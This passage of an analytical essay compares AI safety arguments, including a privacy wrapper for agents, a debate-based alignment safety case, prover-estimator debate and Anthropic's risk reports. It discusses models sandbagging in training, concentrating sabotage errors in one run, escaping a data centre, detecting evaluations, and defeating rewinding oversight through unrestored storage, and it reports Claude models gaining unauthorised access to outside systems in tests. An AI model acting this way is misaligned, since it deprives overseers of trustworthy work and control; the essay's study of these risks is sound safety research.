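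The adversary's view is a more serious problem. In the formal rules, the adversary replaces a source of random numbers that receives everything the model observes. When the model reads unencrypted records, the adversary, under a literal reading of these rules, receives the private data before the wrapper has done anything, so it can easily tell the two worlds apart. The definition needs to separate control over the model from what the person who receives the answer can see.

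The paper also describes two versions of the wrapper. The version in the main text encrypts a forbidden answer and still sends it. The version in an appendix has to block the answer, because even an unreadable message can carry information, for example through its length. An assessor would need to know which version a company runs. The definition also doesn't mention response times, although attackers have used them to recover secrets in TLS.

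All these gaps look repairable, and none of them suggests an attack on the basic design.

### What AgentCrypt leaves out

The guarantee depends on correct tags. In one test, the researchers removed tags from records in ten databases and made 120 requests for them. The system stopped every time without revealing anything. A wrong tag is more dangerous than a missing one, because the wrapper will enforce it without any visible error. Users also have to trust the wrapper's code and the key issuer, whose master key can produce everyone else's keys.

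Some permitted answers can be combined to reveal private information. The wrapper's strict rule would stop most employees from learning even an average salary, so the designers let approved tools release certain results more widely. Suppose one query shows that ten employees earn $80,000 on average, and another shows that nine of them earn $78,000 on average. The totals are $800,000 and $702,000, so the tenth employee earns $98,000. Karthikeyan and colleagues acknowledge that results can reveal information about the underlying data, and suggest adding a separate technique to limit this.

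The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the answers are right. The paper reports full privacy in 914 test scenarios and correct behaviour in about 84%. But the total seems to count the same 144 scenarios four times, once for each type of accidental error, so only 482 would be distinct. In the 338 that the paper classes as attacks, the agents behaved correctly only about 63% of the time. In the 12 modelled on real data thefts, they never behaved correctly, although no private data leaked.

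If the coding company adopted this design, it could limit which customer records its agent reveals, but it would learn nothing about whether the agent's code was safe to release.

### The debate safety case

The UK AI Security Institute's argument is about whether an AI system's work can be trusted. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) imagine a company that uses a slightly superhuman model for AI research. The model works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, and it spends perhaps 12 hours on work that would take people one or two weeks. It then sends back a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. The paper mainly addresses the danger that the model might deliberately produce false results.

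The developers train the model through debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a judge decides who wins. The judge doesn't have to understand the whole answer. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. One debater claims that a function gives the wrong result, and the other defends the function. They narrow the dispute until it depends on which version of a software library the company uses, which a person can quickly look up.

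The safety case has four main claims:

1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game about as well as it can.
2. A model that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a limit, ε.
4. The model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome with so few errors.

Claim 1 requires that the model not deliberately underperform in training. Training can only reward strategies the model tries. If a debater never uses a strong objection, perhaps to keep humans from learning of it, training won't teach the debater to use it. Buhl and colleagues want evidence that the model isn't passing up rewards like this, but write that they don't currently know how to get it. This part of the case is not a worst-case argument, because a model with bad aims might underperform on purpose.

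Claim 2 depends on the judges. Their random mistakes should average out over many debates, but shared biases will not. If judges tend to believe false claims that sound technical, training will teach the model to make such claims.

Claim 4 uses worst-case reasoning, because Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error does as much harm as possible. Suppose the model takes 1,000 actions per run, and sabotage requires ten bad actions in the same run. An error rate of 0.1% allows an average of one bad action per run. If errors were independent, ten or more would occur in about one run in 9 million. But if 0.1% is only an average over many runs, the model could sabotage one run in ten by taking all ten bad actions in that run and none in the other nine. The safety case therefore needs a limit on the number of errors in each run.

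### Why the stakes have to be low

Buhl and colleagues restrict their argument to uses in which a few errors can do only a little damage. They suggest that, ignoring constant factors, the total loss over T decisions would be at most about

ρk√T + ρε′T

Here ρ is the most that one decision can cost, k is the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, and ε′ is the error rate that remains after training. If ρ is $100, k is 10 and ε′ is 0.1%, the limit for a million decisions is about $1 million from the first term and $100,000 from the second. If one decision could expose customers' data at a cost of $50 million, the limit would be $550 billion, which is too high to be useful.

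The paper offers some ideas for riskier uses, such as having the model propose many actions and checking them before it carries one out. But the paper concludes that even its low-stakes argument "is not strong with current techniques".

### Obfuscated arguments

Earlier experiments with human debaters also showed that a dishonest debater can win with an argument that both sides know contains a mistake, if neither can find it. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

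Suppose a debater called Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large secret primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Her opponent, Bob, knows that one of the ten claims is false. To find out which, he would have to factor the number, which is as hard as breaking an RSA key of that size. If he guesses, Alice splits the range he chose into ten smaller ones. After five rounds, the chance that he has picked the false claim every time is 1 in 100,000.

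Prover–estimator debate changes the rules so that Bob doesn't have to find the mistake:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. Alice picks one and argues that Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat these steps with the claim she picked, until they reach one that a person can judge.

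Alice gains very little from hiding the mistake. She earns more the further off Bob was, if she named the right direction. In the example, Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice can't tell which one is false either, so she will probably pick a true one, for which Bob was only ten percentage points too low. If she uses the same trick in the next round, his error shrinks to about one point.

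### What the theorem guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about a debate with d rounds:

- If Alice is honest, knows the answers to her smaller claims and has a stable argument, she earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does.
- For any strategy Alice uses, some Bob limits her average earnings to P/ρ^(d+1) + η. P is the share of questions she answers correctly, and η is a small margin. Bob needs more computation than Alice, but the extra amount is limited.

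Together, these results mean Alice earns most by answering correctly. In these formulas, ρ measures how stable the argument is. If the probability of each smaller claim changes by up to one percentage point, the probability of the conclusion changes by at most ρ points. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and Alice concludes that most studies support it. Changing this conclusion would require overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, and ρ is 4. For a mathematical proof with ten steps that must all be correct, ρ is 10.

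An honest Alice can lose if her argument is unstable, because Bob can defeat it by casting slight doubt on many steps. The protocol then rejects a true answer, which reduces its usefulness but not its safety.

The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because its definition of stability used the wrong type of probability. Three other researchers found and fixed the error, and the corrected paper of July 2026 lists them as authors. The safety case had already been published by then, although Buhl and colleagues had called the protocol's success an open question.

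The corrected proof still doesn't show how to obtain a good Bob. Its procedure for building him requires the correct answers at each step, so nobody could carry it out. Bellare's proof for NMAC similarly relied on an algorithm that exists but that nobody knows how to find. The safety case depends on training finding Bob, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

The theorem's limit on Bob's work is also discouragingly high. Suppose Alice makes ten smaller claims in each of five rounds, ρ is 4, the question is 1,000 bits long, and the developer wants Alice to be right at least 95% of the time. Ignoring constant factors, the limit is about 4 × 10²⁵ calls to Alice's model, or 2⁸⁵. The whole argument has only 100,000 parts at its lowest level, so checking them all would take far less work. A trained Bob might do well with much less work than the limit allows, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.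 For now, the theorem is more useful as guidance on how to design debates, much as the designers of lattice encryption used Regev's theorem.

### Progress in 2026

Debate also assumes that at least one debater is honest, and a developer can't count on that if both are copies of a model with bad aims. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, showed how to remove this assumption for some tasks. In their method, a single AI system, called the prover, has to convince a checker that it has carried out a long calculation correctly. The calculation may include many questions that only human judgment can answer.

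Other researchers had proved that no such method works for every calculation, because a single wrong human answer might change the result, so the checker would have to verify them all. Chen, Kalai and Xi therefore require the calculation to be robust, meaning that the result stays the same if a small share of the human answers change. If that share is 5%, a prover can support a false result only by misreporting more than 5% of the answers. A checker who verifies a random sample of 60 answers will usually find at least one that was misreported.

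The prover must not be able to change its answers once it knows which ones the checker will examine. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prevent this, which relies on a developer's ability to save and restore an AI model's state. The checker asks about one answer, restores the model to its earlier state, and asks about another. The model doesn't remember the first question, so it can't adapt its second reply to it.

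In an experiment, a small program that recognises handwritten digits took the place of the human judge. The checker typically ran it 76 times, even for a task that would otherwise have needed 67 million runs. The chance of accepting a false result was at most 2⁻⁴⁰, but the checker saved time only on tasks that would otherwise have needed more than about seven million runs.

Guan and colleagues warn that their guarantee fails if the model can store information somewhere the checker doesn't restore. A shared notebook like the coding company's would break it. The method also treats the judge's answers as correct, so it doesn't correct for human bias. A developer would first have to express the research task as an exact calculation, which is rarely possible for the open-ended questions in the safety case.

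### Scoring the two arguments

In this table, 0 means that an essential element is missing and 3 means that an assessor could rely on it.

| Check | AgentCrypt | Debate safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of the claim | **2.** The game is explicit, but its rules don't properly limit what the adversary sees | **1.** The four claims are clear, but the error limit and the number of bad actions needed have no values |
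| Reasoning | **1.** The design is simple, but there is no written proof | **1.** The structure is explicit, but several steps have no support yet |
| Match with deployment | **2.** Developers have built the system, though the paper describes two versions of the wrapper | **1.** The deployment is imaginary, though described in some detail |
| Assumptions | **2.** People can check the tags, the wrapper and the key issuer | **0.** Nobody knows how to show that the model isn't underperforming in training |
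| Numbers | **1.** The paper gives no limit on the adversary's chance of success, but the encryption has been studied | **0.** There is no estimate of the risk, and the theorem's limits are impractical |
| Evidence | **2.** No leaks in hundreds of scenarios, and safe behaviour when tags were missing | **1.** Debate has helped judges in some experiments but not in others |
| Visibility of failure | **1.** A missing tag stops the system, but a wrong tag gives no sign | **1.** Alice's earnings can reveal failed training, but only if Bob is really trying |

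Adding up the scores would be misleading, because a single false assumption can defeat an argument that does well on everything else.

AgentCrypt scores higher than the debate safety case because an ordinary program can enforce its privacy guarantee without judging what the model's output means. If it is unclear whether an answer would reveal private data, the program can withhold the answer and the guarantee still holds. The agents in AgentCrypt's tests could also give wrong answers without violating the guarantee. In the debate safety case, the danger is wrong answers, and no ordinary program can decide whether a research result is true.

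That danger is also greater, because a leaked salary harms a few people, whereas false safety research could lead a company to trust a dangerous successor to the model that produced it. A developer shouldn't choose the narrower problem just because it is easier to score well on. A developer that protected its records with something like AgentCrypt would still need a separate argument about sabotage.

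### The objection from safety engineering

Safety engineers object that AI safety cases depart from established practice. In Britain's nuclear and offshore oil industries, engineers normally start by listing the ways a whole installation could hurt people, then show how they control each one. They keep the safety case up to date throughout the installation's life, and a regulator can stop them from operating without an adequate case. AI researchers often start instead from a promising technique and look for a setting where it would be enough.

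In their debate safety case, Buhl and colleagues identify three threats: false research, malicious code hidden in the output, and the model's escape from the data centre. They work through only the first. They also note that a second copy of the model, which would advise the company's staff, needs its own safety case.

The sketch is a research plan with explicitly hypothetical details, so it doesn't have to be complete. A company that used it to justify a real deployment would deserve the criticism. But the traditional methods also need to change for AI, because engineers developed them mainly for parts that fail by accident, not for a component that might look for a hazard the engineers hadn't listed.

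### What a leading developer relies on

Anthropic's latest full risk report, from August 2026, relies mainly on evidence about its models' tendencies and abilities, not on a worst-case claim. It argues over about twelve pages that undiscovered severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. The evidence comes from experience with earlier models, training processes designed to be adversarial, how Anthropic trained the current models, and an assessment of their behaviour. The claim closest to a worst-case argument, about mitigating pervasive misalignment, takes up less than a page.

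Anthropic acknowledges, as one of the report's limitations, that its models may detect evaluations more often than it believes, which would weaken this evidence.

Outside review has been limited. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a trust with the power to request an external review had not requested one. METR later reviewed the section on misalignment, but Jurkovic and colleagues called their work "relatively lightweight" and expected different terms for future reviews.

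Anthropic has become less confident over the past year. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible". The *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, September 2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", because of incidents during cybersecurity tests.

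Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet, and nobody noticed at the time.

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test records and found three incidents, but it had overlooked some tests with internet access. In August, while preparing records for METR, it found a fourth incident, which had taken place about seven months earlier, in January. It then scanned about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.
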